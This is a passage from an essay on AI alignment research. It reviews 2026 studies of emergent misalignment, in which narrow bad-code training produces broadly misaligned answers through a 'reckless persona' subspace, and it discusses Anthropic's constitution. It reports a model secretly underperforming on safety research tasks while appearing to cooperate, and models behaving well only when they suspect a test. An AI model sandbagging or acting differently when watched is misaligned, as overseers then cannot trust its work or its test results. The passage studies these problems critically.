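Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, compares two explanations for why training a model to write bad code also changes its behaviour on other subjects. The model might treat the code as evidence about what kind of author it is imitating, and then imitate that author on every subject. Or the changes that make it write bad code might happen to alter other behaviour too. Nadaf ran identical replies through a model with 14 billion parameters, first telling it that the speaker was dangerously reckless and then that the speaker was careful. The differences between the hidden states gave a small set of directions, which were similar for four unrelated subjects. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. Adding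 the identified directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

This supports the idea that the model already represented something like a reckless character, and that narrow training made it act like one. However, blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the result doesn't show that developers could teach a narrow skill without its wider effects. Nadaf also did not find the difference between intentions in this model's answers. Training on ordinary insecure code produced 1.8 to 5.2% misaligned answers, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% when the code was presented as educational.

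Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. They also found that most of the models' apparent rapid recovery after a little training on good examples disappeared once they took the length of the replies into account. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which tested eight models and thirteen sets of training data, warns that two models with the same overall rate of misalignment may be misbehaving in different ways. The rates from different experiments therefore can't simply be compared.

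These results give the optimistic argument some support. If a few bad examples in one area can affect behaviour in many others, good examples may do the same, which could partly explain why assistants behave decently on topics that fine-tuning didn't cover. But a person who learned to write careless code and then started recommending murder would not seem to have had firm values to begin with. A model that has learned the concepts of kindness and cruelty can act out either, and a fairly small amount of training can affect which it does.

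### Reasons, doubts and tests

If the apparent reason for an act affects what a model learns from it, explaining the reasons for good conduct may help. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models mostly explains why a model should act in certain ways, whereas the earlier version listed principles. It keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. It also tells the model that, when its aims conflict, avoiding interference with appropriate human oversight should generally come before its other ethical commitments. Anthropic's reason is that training might give the model bad values or mistaken beliefs.

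That ordering is a sensible precaution if training can go wrong without anyone noticing. Under it, a system that had absorbed the values of the slaveholding state would still let people correct it, although this only helps if the people in charge have better values. The constitution describes what Anthropic hopes its models will care about. We have to judge from their behaviour whether they do, since a model could learn to repeat the explanations without being motivated by them.

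Behaviour can also reveal a moral judgement that the developers didn't want. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research tasks without saying so, and that this was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks. OpenAI didn't find the exact cause. If the doubts were responsible, the model's moral judgements influenced its behaviour, as the optimistic argument requires. But a conscientious employee with the same doubts would refuse openly, and OpenAI thinks that refusing would arguably have been right for many of the tasks. The model instead appeared to cooperate while doing the work badly. A system can apparently act on one moral consideration while neglecting another, such as honesty, that should have governed how it acted.

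Good behaviour is harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested, as some recent models often do. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test and misbehaves half the time when it doesn't (these numbers are invented too). If it never suspected a test, its chance of passing ten in a row would be about one in 1,000, so a perfect record would be strong evidence that a model wasn't of this kind. If it had a 90% chance of recognising each test, it would have a 60% chance of passing all ten. Testers would then learn very little from a perfect record, and even less as models got better at recognising tests.
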